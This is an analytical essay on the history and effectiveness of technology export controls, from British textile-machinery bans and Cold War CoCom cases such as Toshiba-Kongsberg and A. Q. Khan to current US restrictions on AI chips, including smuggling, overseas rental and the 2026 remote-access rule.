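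Copying ran into similar obstacles. In the late 1970s a Moscow institute took apart several American oil-well pumps and tried to reproduce them. But officials would not supply the nickel and other metals that made the originals durable, because they reserved them for defence.

This example also shows the limits of the CIA's figures, which come mostly from civilian industry. Defence and energy projects got money, materials and attention quickly. Export controls were chiefly meant to slow military projects, which these delays affected least.

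Soviet organizations also competed with one another. According to Galeev and Sastry, Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. The electronics ministry supplied chips to the ministry that made most Soviet minicomputers, but decided to build competing minicomputers of its own. The CIA expected serious conflict between the two ministries.

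Soviet computer makers also lacked a large civilian market. DEC had nearly 100,000 PDP-11s installed around the world by the end of 1981, whereas a Soviet official had hoped in 1979 to be making 1,000 SM computers a year by 1982. Western companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Low production hurt quality as well as supply. When a factory makes a chip in very large numbers, its engineers soon learn which steps spoil the most chips, and they fix them. Soviet factories made too few to learn this quickly. Politics was another obstacle, because Soviet officials feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information. Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet computers rarely sold even elsewhere in the Eastern bloc, so exports didn't make up for the small home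 market.

### East German espionage

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson measured what East Germany, a Soviet ally, gained from stolen technology. They used its foreign intelligence service's database of information from informants to work out how much reached each industry from 1970 to 1989. They compared this with the gap in total factor productivity between East and West German firms in the same industry. Total factor productivity is the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it is a rough measure of technology and organisation. If espionage helped, industries that received more information should afterwards have narrowed the gap more.

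Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the average productivity gap between East and West Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. A small number of high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the benefit, and the industries closest to the West German level gained most. Absorptive capacity would explain why those industries gained most, since an industry that already does nearly everything well can use the piece it lacks.

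The study also suggests that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research. It supports the charge that copying weakens domestic innovation better than the Ryad case does, because it compares many industries over two decades. However, East German production statistics are unreliable, and the intelligence service may have sent more information to industries that were about to improve anyway. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that communist economies could not benefit from what they took, even though East Germany ended the Cold War far behind the West.

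### What CoCom contributed

All this makes it difficult to say how much of the Soviet lag was due to CoCom. The main judgements measure different things.

| Source | Judgement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, Defense Department, 1978 | 2 to 5 years | American lead in electronics to which controls contributed |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | From 10–12 years down to 4–6 | Whole Western lead in microelectronics |
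| CIA report of 1986, in Merton | 8 to 9 years, with controls "possibly" a factor | Whole American lead in semiconductors |
| Philip Hanson, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* | "Probably" an important constraint | Effect on Soviet military capability |
| Galeev and Sastry | It "worked" | Overall result of CoCom |
| Levin and colleagues | No substantial evidence of a significant effect | Earlier studies of Soviet technology |

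Only Mountain, who was running the controls, estimated how much they contributed. The Pentagon's figures describe the whole lead, whatever its causes, and how fast it shrank as Western equipment got through. If that equipment saved the Soviets about six years, the figures suggest that controls could have had a large effect, but also that the actual ones leaked badly. CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, and companies based in the United States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip plant, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

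Galeev and Sastry give CoCom the most credit, but offer little evidence to separate its effect from that of Soviet disorganisation. Merton suggests that the strongest indirect evidence may be how hard the Soviets lobbied against the controls. The lobbying shows that they wanted the goods, but not that they would have used them well.

Levin and colleagues point out that the technology gap persisted even though the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later. They conclude that Soviet organisation mattered more than the controls, and that restricting technology will not change the rate of innovation in a country that cannot use it to innovate. But a gap can persist and still shrink, as the Pentagon believed this one did. A factory running on imported machines could also supply chips for the missile programme without producing any innovations.

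James Noren, a CIA economist, wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about controls because the allies often didn't join them and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc. The lack of good evidence also makes a finding of no effect less informative than it sounds. Merton reports that in 1979 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment found no agreement even on how much Western technology had helped the Soviet military.

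The CIA's 1986 report blamed Soviet production and management more than export controls for a lag of eight to nine years. If those failings explain more than half of the lag, controls explain roughly four years at most. This division is somewhat artificial because the causes affect each other. For example, a ban on buying chipmaking equipment does more harm to a country that cannot build its own.

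The effect must also have varied by product. CoCom can hardly have delayed the copying of the 8080A by much, since Soviet collectors obtained sample chips easily. It probably did more to keep out production equipment, which the Soviets needed in quantity and had to get through smugglers, often without the maker's engineers to install it. Hanson's "probably" seems about right, and a delay of around two years in chip production would fit most of the evidence. With performance doubling every two years, that delay would have left Soviet factories making chips with half the performance they could otherwise have achieved.

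## Machine tools and skilled people as carriers of manufacturing ability

Long before CoCom, Britain tried to keep its competitors from getting production machinery and the workers who understood it. Parliament restricted the workers first. In 1719, after John Law, the Scot who ran France's finances, had recruited British watchmakers and ironworkers, it made enticing skilled craftsmen abroad a crime. A recruiter risked a £100 fine and three months in prison. A craftsman who did not return within six months of an official warning lost his land and his rights as a British subject.

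Reliable textbooks and technical journals hardly existed, so a foreign manufacturer who wanted a British process usually had to hire someone who used it. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, did this for the French government for several decades. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he obtained samples of products and tools and persuaded experienced English workmen to move to France. Parliament responded with more laws. In 1750 it raised the fine for recruiting to £500 a worker and banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk cloth. It extended the export ban to cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and to models and plans in 1781.

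### Samuel Slater and the spread of cotton mills

Foreigners most wanted Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame. Samuel Slater learned to run it as an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's former partner. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for the United States, where manufacturing societies were encouraging skilled workers to immigrate. He reportedly dressed as a farm labourer and carried no drawings.

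Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought spinning machines that local mechanics had built in imitation of British ones, but they didn't work properly. Slater rebuilt the machinery from memory with the help of a carpenter and a blacksmith. By December 1790, about a year after he landed, the mill at Pawtucket was spinning cotton on 72 spindles. Brown had the same money and local workshops before and after Slater arrived, so this is unusually good evidence of what one experienced person can add. Slater also needed those workshops to forge and turn the parts.

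Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, so the Americans were 19 years behind. Continental Europe was quicker, as Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a mill of the same type near Düsseldorf in 1784 and named it Cromford. At the end of the 1790s Lieven Bauwens, a tanner from Ghent, smuggled a later type of spinning machine out of Britain in pieces and hired British workers to assemble and run it. The power loom took longer to cross the Atlantic, but it also spread slowly in Britain. Edmund Cartwright patented his in 1785, and Britain had only about 2,400 in 1813. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, and his company had looms running in Massachusetts by about 1814.

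An industry took much longer to build than a single mill. Albert Gallatin, the American Treasury secretary, counted 15 American cotton mills with about 8,000 spindles at the start of 1808, and about 31,000 spindles at the end of 1809. Britain had roughly five million in 1811. The historian David Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* finds that entrepreneurs around Philadelphia adopted only some of the new technology, and that market forces and technical constraints influenced their timing, along with efforts to help or hinder them. Jeremy doesn't attribute the pace of transfer mainly to British law.

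### Why Parliament gave up

The bans were hard to enforce. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from Board of Trade records that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, mentions that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance. When smugglers can insure their shipments, a ban works more like a tax. For example, if a smuggler pays £30 to insure a £100 machine, the foreign buyer can still get it for about £130.

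A ban on emigration is even harder to enforce because it has to stop almost everyone. Suppose 100 people know how to build a machine and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving. The chance that all of them stay is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Not every emigrant could do what Slater did, but his case shows that one could be enough. Recruiters still seek know-how this way, as when Chinese chip companies hire engineers from ASML and TSMC.

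British manufacturers disagreed about the bans. Many cotton masters wanted to deny machinery to their foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell it to them. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many industrialists opposed the policy because it limited their market and encouraged other countries to make strenuous efforts of their own. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was a good example of the second effect. He began building spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's works later became a serious competitor to British engineers.

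Parliament legalised the emigration of craftsmen in 1824, and the next year it let the Board of Trade license some exports of machinery. A mechanic could now legally move to Belgium and build a spinning machine for a customer there, but his old employer could not legally ship that customer the same machine. The Board also licensed the export of many machine tools, which foreigners could use to make textile machinery themselves. Parliament repealed the remaining restrictions in 1843. The machine makers had an interest in calling the bans futile, but by then they were largely right, since mechanics on the continent had been building textile machines for more than forty years.

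### The milling machines at Leningrad

In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut large ship propellers very accurately. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, approached a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, which took the request to Toshiba Machine. The Toshiba electronics group owned just over half of Toshiba Machine. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) dates the first deal to April 1981. Toshiba Machine supplied four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers and software to run them. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four less capable machines for $10.7 million.

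CoCom members could not sell the Soviet Union machine tools that moved along more than two axes at once, and the first four machines used nine. The companies got export approval by lying. Toshiba Machine gave the Japanese trade ministry the name of a permitted model and said the customer was a civilian plant connected with electricity supply. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for simpler machinery and labelled them as spare parts. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the companies also downgraded the machines before shipping them, and Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad.

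Each of the larger machines was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. Equipment that large is hard to smuggle, but the sellers only had to hide what the machines could do. In practice, the Norwegian authorities left much of the checking to the exporters. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, and many European engineers saw CoCom's rules as a way of protecting American industry.

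As part of the sale, Kongsberg's specialists also set up the computers in the Leningrad factory, and the company signed a five-year service agreement. Two of the larger machines were in place by December 1983, and all four of the later ones were running by the end of 1984. Soviet shipbuilders therefore had a working production line within about three years of the first contract.

The licensing system did not detect the sale. There are two accounts of how it was discovered, and both may be partly true. In one, a Wako Koeki employee fell out with his colleagues and wrote to CoCom in Paris. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a version of the second account and dates the discovery to 1987, but the letter had reached CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo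 with the details a year later, but the Japanese government remained evasive. It began a full investigation only when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger contacted the Japanese defence minister directly. The Norwegian police confirmed Kongsberg's part in the spring of 1987.

### The penalties

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which may have cost the company more than $100 million. It also barred C. Itoh, the trading house that had brokered the sale, from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did two executives of the parent company. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. A member of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years.

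A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the first sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A three-year time limit had expired before prosecutors could charge them over the machines. Toshiba, the parent company, commissioned an inquiry from a New York law firm, which found that Toshiba Machine had silenced whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

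Other companies also made illegal sales to the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 sophisticated milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Many went to military plants. If these figures are right, the eight Japanese machines were a small part of a trade that CoCom had failed to stop.

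### Whether the machines made Soviet submarines quiet

Navies find submarines mainly by listening, and American politicians claimed that the Leningrad machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. The United States estimated that a new generation of anti-submarine equipment would cost about $30 billion and sought damages from Japan and Norway, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987). King's College London cites estimates of the harm from $1 billion to $100 billion, which are too far apart to be reliable measurements.

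The dates are a problem for the claim, because the Victor III, a Soviet attack submarine that was much quieter than its predecessors, appeared in the late 1970s, several years before the machines reached Leningrad. The Soviets also already had a reason to work on noise. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the KGB in the late 1960s, and Moscow learned from his material how easily the Americans were tracking its submarines. Popular histories such as The National Interest's *Victor III* credit him with much of the improvement. He probably deserves some of the credit, but Soviet engineers still had to work out how to make the submarines quieter.

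A submarine's noise comes from its machinery, its propeller and its movement through the water. If a new propeller alone made a submarine twenty times quieter, the old one must have produced at least 95 per cent of the noise, because the other sources would still be there. That could be true at certain speeds or for certain sounds, but it is unlikely overall. Diesel submarines running on batteries were already very quiet, and they have propellers too, which suggests that much of a nuclear submarine's noise came from its machinery. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, said that the Soviets had by and large not stolen or bought their submarine advances from the United States, except in acoustics and production technology.

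The Leningrad machines probably mattered as production technology. Soviet researchers had published important work on propellers by 1974, and both Norwegian and American experts thought that Soviet craftsmen could finish a quiet propeller by hand. But hand finishing took a great deal of skilled time, and the Soviet navy had around 300 submarines. In an invented example, a workshop that finishes 15 good propellers a year would need 20 years to equip such a fleet, while one that finishes 60 would need five. The Norwegian government considered this extra capacity the real harm. The machines probably also made it easier to produce the more complicated propellers of the Akula, a very quiet attack submarine that entered service in the mid-1980s.

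Some evidence points to a larger effect. American submarines reportedly followed a noisy Soviet boat back to port and found it much quieter when it came out again, which suggests a new propeller. But it isn't certain that Toshiba's machines cut the propeller. The company claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the Soviets already had French equipment that could do the job. Toshiba wanted to reduce its share of the blame, but the Norwegian police did find French machines with Kongsberg controls. The largest Japanese machines may have been used mostly to make propellers for aircraft carriers.

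Western machine tools, including Toshiba's, probably let the Soviets fit quiet propellers to more submarines several years sooner, but the Soviets probably did most of the work that made their newest submarines quiet. The $30 billion estimate is therefore a poor measure of what the sale cost. The United States had already spent or budgeted about $15 billion between 1983 and 1987 for new ways of detecting submarines, many of which it would have needed even without the sale.

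### The Bryant grinders

The machines in the Toshiba case were exported illegally, but in 1972 the US government licensed the sale of 164 grinding machines from the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont to the Soviet Union. The Bryant machines finished the surfaces of very small, precise ball bearings, which go into missile guidance instruments and many civilian products. The government had stopped a smaller sale of the same kind in the early 1960s after the Defense Department objected.

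Critics later blamed the machines for the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Sutton's polemical book *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy* includes American ball bearings in its case that the West armed its enemy. Supporters of the sale replied that the Soviets could buy similar machines elsewhere. The dates help the supporters a little, because the SS-18, the heavy missile that most alarmed the Americans, began flight tests in early 1973. Its designers must have chosen the guidance system before the grinders could have made any bearings for it.

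The grinders could still have helped with the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s, whose designers concentrated on guidance and on the stage that releases the warheads. But these missiles were less accurate than the critics believed. American intelligence estimated that they landed within about 220 to 280 metres of their targets. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), a study of the build-up that made Americans fear for their own missiles, cites flight tests showing that accuracy improved but remained significantly worse than that. The CIA's narrower claim, that the grinders let the Soviets make precision bearings sooner, is much easier to accept than the claim that they made Soviet missiles accurate.

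### A. Q. Khan and Pakistan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took home designs rather than machines. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or material for nuclear weapons. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that within a week Khan was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo with his employers' consent but without official clearance.

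India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his services. Later that year, Urenco's Dutch partner assigned him to translate documents on the more advanced German centrifuges, and he spent 16 days with the documents unsupervised. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers of parts and materials.

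Weak Dutch security had made this easy. According to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, a misunderstanding led FDO to give Khan secret papers that his clearance did not cover. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and asked staff to photograph drawings for him. The file gives no reason to believe that he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. Laufer, however, says that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started work, because he asked about matters outside his job. If so, the Dutch suspected him for up to three years while he still had access.

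The clearance system was also unsuited to the problem. It tested whether a person could keep Dutch secrets, and officials assumed that anyone who passed could safely see material useful for making weapons. Nobody was responsible for asking where an employee might later want to use his knowledge. In the mid-1970s the Dutch may not have thought of Pakistan as a country that would try to build a bomb.

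Pakistan could not buy a finished centrifuge, so it bought the parts. In August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium began ordering electrical equipment from a Dutch company. Pakistan also ordered 6,200 steel tubes, and Khan visited the factory that made them. Khan knew which firms supplied Almelo, so Pakistan did not have to find suitable manufacturers by trial and error. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) notes that he had learned at Almelo who the German suppliers were, and describes later German prosecutions for illegal nuclear exports to Pakistan.

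A single part can have an innocent use, and a supplier sees only its own order. Export rules were also vague. The main supplier countries agreed in the 1970s to control equipment designed for enrichment but did not list centrifuge components until 1984. Pakistan kept trying to buy parts even after that. The U.S. Department of State's *Export of Uranium Enrichment equipment to Pakistan* (1985) concerns Pakistani agents looking for aluminium tubes in West Germany ten years after Khan's return.

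Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left the Netherlands. Dutch and German scientists had been working on centrifuges since the 1950s. Pakistan did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s. As with Slater's mill, producing useful quantities took much longer than getting a first example to work.

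Laufer writes that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could follow his activities. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not been properly summoned.

Kerr's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* explains how Khan later turned his purchasing contacts into a sales network. Libya, one of its customers, shows how much Khan himself had contributed to Pakistan's success. From 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and components for 200 more, and in 2000 it ordered parts for another 10,000. When it gave up the programme in December 2003, it had not enriched any uranium. Libya had spent six years with better hardware than Khan carried home in 1975, but it had nobody like him to get it working. The comparison isn't quite fair,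 because the network had not delivered everything Libya ordered.

### Which controls failed, and whether a ban on products would have helped

| Case | What crossed the border | What failed | Time to first production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater | A trained worker | Ban on emigration | About 1 year after he arrived |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | Machines, software and service | Licensing based on the sellers' descriptions | About 3 years after the first contract |
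| Bryant | Machines | Nothing, since Washington approved the sale | Probably a few years |
| Khan | Designs, supplier contacts and then parts | Security vetting, then export controls on parts | Less than 2½ years after he left |

The times in the table can mislead, because the machines at Leningrad started at full scale while Slater and Khan each began with a small installation. A machine also gives its buyer only the ability to carry out the step it performs. The Soviets could cut propellers in 1984, but if the machines had worn out, they would have needed new ones from abroad or a machine-tool industry able to replace them. Slater could repair whatever broke, build another mill and train other people to build more.

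The controls most likely to have worked were different in each case. Britain could not have kept every skilled mechanic at home. The Dutch only had to keep secret papers from one employee, and an ordinary check of his clearance would have done that. Japan and Norway could have sent an engineer to inspect the machines before they left, although the disguise might have fooled an engineer in a hurry. There were only a few such machines, so inspecting them would have cost little.

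A ban on finished products would have made little difference to any of these buyers. No Western government was offering the Soviet navy submarine propellers, and Pakistan could not buy complete centrifuges even before Khan came home. A ban on precision bearings would have hurt the Soviets only until they had machines to make their own. A British ban on selling cloth would probably have helped the Americans. The number of American spindles rose from about 8,000 to 31,000 in 1808 and 1809, just after President Jefferson's embargo cut off most imports of British cloth.

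## Hardware that a rival uses without copying it

Banning a finished product matters much more when the buyer mainly wants to use it rather than copy it, as with computers for scientific work. In 1986 the CIA reportedly estimated that all the computing power available to Soviet scientists equalled between one and ten Cray-1s. The Cray-1 was an American supercomputer from 1976 that could do up to 160 million arithmetic operations a second. On that estimate, one imported Cray-1 would have added 10 to 100 per cent to Soviet scientific computing power, even if no Soviet engineer had tried to copy it.

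The agency was evidently unsure, but the rough size is plausible. The Soviets built about 350 of Lebedev's BESM-6 computers, each of which carried out about a million operations a second. Together they would have matched about two Cray-1s, and newer Soviet computers would have added more.

One fast computer is also more useful than the same capacity spread over hundreds of slow ones. Simulating the airflow around a missile takes thousands of steps, each of which depends on the results of the one before. A hundred institutes with a BESM-6 each could run a hundred small simulations, but they couldn't easily combine their machines to run one large one. A Cray-1 might therefore have let Soviet designers do calculations that they couldn't do before.

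The percentages apply only if the buyer can keep the machine running. A supercomputer needs spare parts and specialists, so its supplier keeps some influence over what the buyer can do with it.

### The VAX diversion of 1983

The best-known attempt to smuggle computers to the Soviet Union involved the VAX, a smaller machine from DEC, whose PDP-11 the Soviets had already copied. The exporters shipped the components legally from New York to South Africa, where the components changed owners several times, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The components then travelled through northern Europe towards the Soviet Union.

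The smugglers nearly succeeded, according to Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*. American officials warned West Germany only a day before the Swedish container ship *Elgaren* was due in Hamburg for a seven-hour stop. A judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, and three appeal judges overruled him as the deadline approached. In *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983), the US Treasury secretary thanked the West German finance minister for the equipment's detention on 9 November. Twelve days later, Swedish authorities stopped another part of the shipment at Helsingborg an hour before it was due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983).

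American officials called the equipment held in Sweden a complete missile guiding system. This was probably an exaggeration, since the VAX was a general-purpose computer that engineers could use to design missiles or run a payroll. Galeev and Sastry call it a supercomputer, but a VAX processor of the time was only about as fast as the Soviet BESM-6. They also say that the diversion directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design, which could be true only of the shipments that got through, not of the computers that customs officers seized.

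A VAX was valuable mainly because of its software. Western engineers had written many design programs for it, and a Soviet institute with a real VAX could run them unchanged, without waiting for a Soviet copy of the machine.

The original export was legal, so the controls depended on somebody noticing what happened to the machines afterwards. The United States claimed authority over re-exports, but it still needed a German court and the Swedish government to act on its information. The Defense Department later traded the seized VAXes to the US Air Force for an old IBM computer, which the department used to track export licences.

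### What 100,000 AI chips can do

The same reasoning applies to AI chips, on a much larger scale. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations.

An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. A cluster of 100,000 would then do 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, to do 5 × 10^26 operations.

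| Number of H200-class chips | Time to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 750 | 53 years |

The times in the table are calculated for chips that all work on one model throughout, use 16-bit arithmetic, and are connected by a network fast enough to keep them in step. A developer who managed to train with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the times, and better training methods could reduce the number of operations. Chip breakdowns would lengthen the times, and developers also need a lot of computing for experiments before the main run. The figure for Grok 4 is an outside estimate.

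Even with a large margin for error, the buyer of 100,000 chips could train such a model within a year of switching them on. It could then use the same chips to train a successor or serve customers. China's engineers have spent far longer than a year trying to make equivalent chips. A buyer in a hurry would gain much more from using the hardware than from anything its engineers could learn by taking it apart.

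### Military uses that need few chips

A limit on the number of chips does little to prevent military work that needs only a few of them. An H200 can do about 34 trillion operations a second with the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations usually require, which makes it about 200,000 times as fast as a Cray-1. A single chip therefore provides far more computing power than Soviet scientists had in 1986, and no government can expect to keep a large country from getting a few. A state could design a respectable missile with a computer that fits on a desk, although weapons laboratories now run much bigger simulations and would like thousands of chips.

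Using a trained AI model takes much less hardware than training one. Training requires a huge cluster for months, but a military unit might need only a few servers to analyse satellite photographs with the finished model. A drone can recognise targets with one small chip. Anyone can download the published weights of some of the best models.

Limits on quantity are therefore aimed at training the most advanced models and running them for very large numbers of users. These uses may matter more than anything a few chips can do, particularly if the best models become much more capable than the rest. But missile guidance is the wrong example for a government to use in justifying these limits, because it needs only a few chips.

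### How restricted chips reach Chinese developers

Nobody knows how many restricted chips smugglers have taken into China. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. A single developer with 140,000 H200-class chips could have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about 103 days. Many buyers presumably shared the chips, so this is the most that a year of smuggling at the median estimate could have done for any one developer.

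Court cases account for much smaller numbers. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case in which a Texas company and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At a rough price of $30,000 a chip, this case and the $390 million of servers in the Singapore prosecution would together cover fewer than 20,000 chips. Prosecutors find only some of the trade, so the higher estimates could still be right.

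Chinese AI companies may have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips outside China, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, without the licences they needed (Quartz, 2026). The opportunity arose in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation requiring licences for AI chips around the world. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance explaining that sales to companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence. The bureau maintained that this requirement dated from 2023, but some exporters had apparently not understood it that way.

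Renting chips was easier still. In October 2023 the United States banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule didn't make clear whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that rented time on it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and how data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but a company that could apparently rent them lawfully had less reason to pay a smuggler.

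Renting is also the clearest case of use without copying. The customer can train a model and keep the weights, but has no physical access to the chip and so cannot take it apart.

A model's weights may contain evidence that it was trained on restricted hardware. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models with published weights, which suggest that the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. American officials had already claimed that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were using such chips. The inference is plausible because a chip rounds the numbers it works with, and successive generations of chips support different number formats. But a developer might produce similar rounding with software on another chip, so researchers need to compare the patterns carefully with those in models whose training hardware is known.

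Even a reliable match would not show how the developer got access to the chips. A model trained on smuggled Blackwells in China could have the same patterns as one trained on rented Blackwells in Malaysia. The match also would not show how many chips the developer used, which matters most for judging how much the controls held the developer back.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The American government addressed renting in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule filed on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The requirement also applies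 if a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Officials decide applications case by case.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200's TPP is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to 750 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Chips in linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

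A customer with 750 chips would need 53 years to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, so the threshold is low enough to prevent that kind of training. It still allows serious work. DeepSeek reported training V3, its December 2024 model, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same run would take about five months on 750 chips of similar speed.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Operators already doing so have 90 days to get one if they want to continue, or they risk restrictions on future exports. An exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

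Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show shoppers or social media users, are exempt. The bureau says they do not pose the same threat. Tencent and ByteDance have genuine uses for such systems, but a customer could use the same chips to train a language model, so the exemption has the same weakness that the Bucy panel saw in promises about end use.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip controls generally assume the ability to check how buyers use hardware, and to detect diversion and remote access, without providing the means. Some means exist for rented computing. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, electricity use and network traffic for billing, and researchers have identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy. However, nobody was trying to hide the training in those cases, and a customer can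 divide its work among several providers. Counters built into the chips would be harder to avoid, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

The rule's legal basis is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing as a service was outside its export regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed the legislation. It now says the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. A company that relied on the earlier advice has a fair complaint, and a court might agree.

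### Why control coalitions weaken

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, predicts that controls on China will leak more over time. Its argument begins with the pressure to expand the control list. Officials intend to restrict only a few militarily important technologies, an approach that President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described as a "small yard" with a "high fence". But civilian industry supports military power, so there is always a case for adding another product. After the Korean War began, and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy". They also used controls as a general weapon of foreign policy, and politicians at home had reasons to look tough.

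With a longer control list, customs officers have more to check and exporters lose more sales. America's allies are usually affected most, because they sell more to the rival and feel less threatened by it. They ask for exceptions, as CoCom's members did by the thousand during détente, or put little effort into enforcement. The United States then punishes foreign companies or threatens their governments, which makes those governments resent the system and cooperate even less. Once one ally lets its companies sell, companies elsewhere can see that they are losing orders without keeping the goods from the rival.

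CoCom's history partly supports this account. Galeev and Sastry note that its early lists even included typewriters, and that members mostly overlooked evasion, with the Toshiba-Kongsberg case a rare exception. But a new threat can revive a coalition, at least for a while. The United States tightened its controls again after the lax 1970s, and CoCom outlasted the Soviet Union.

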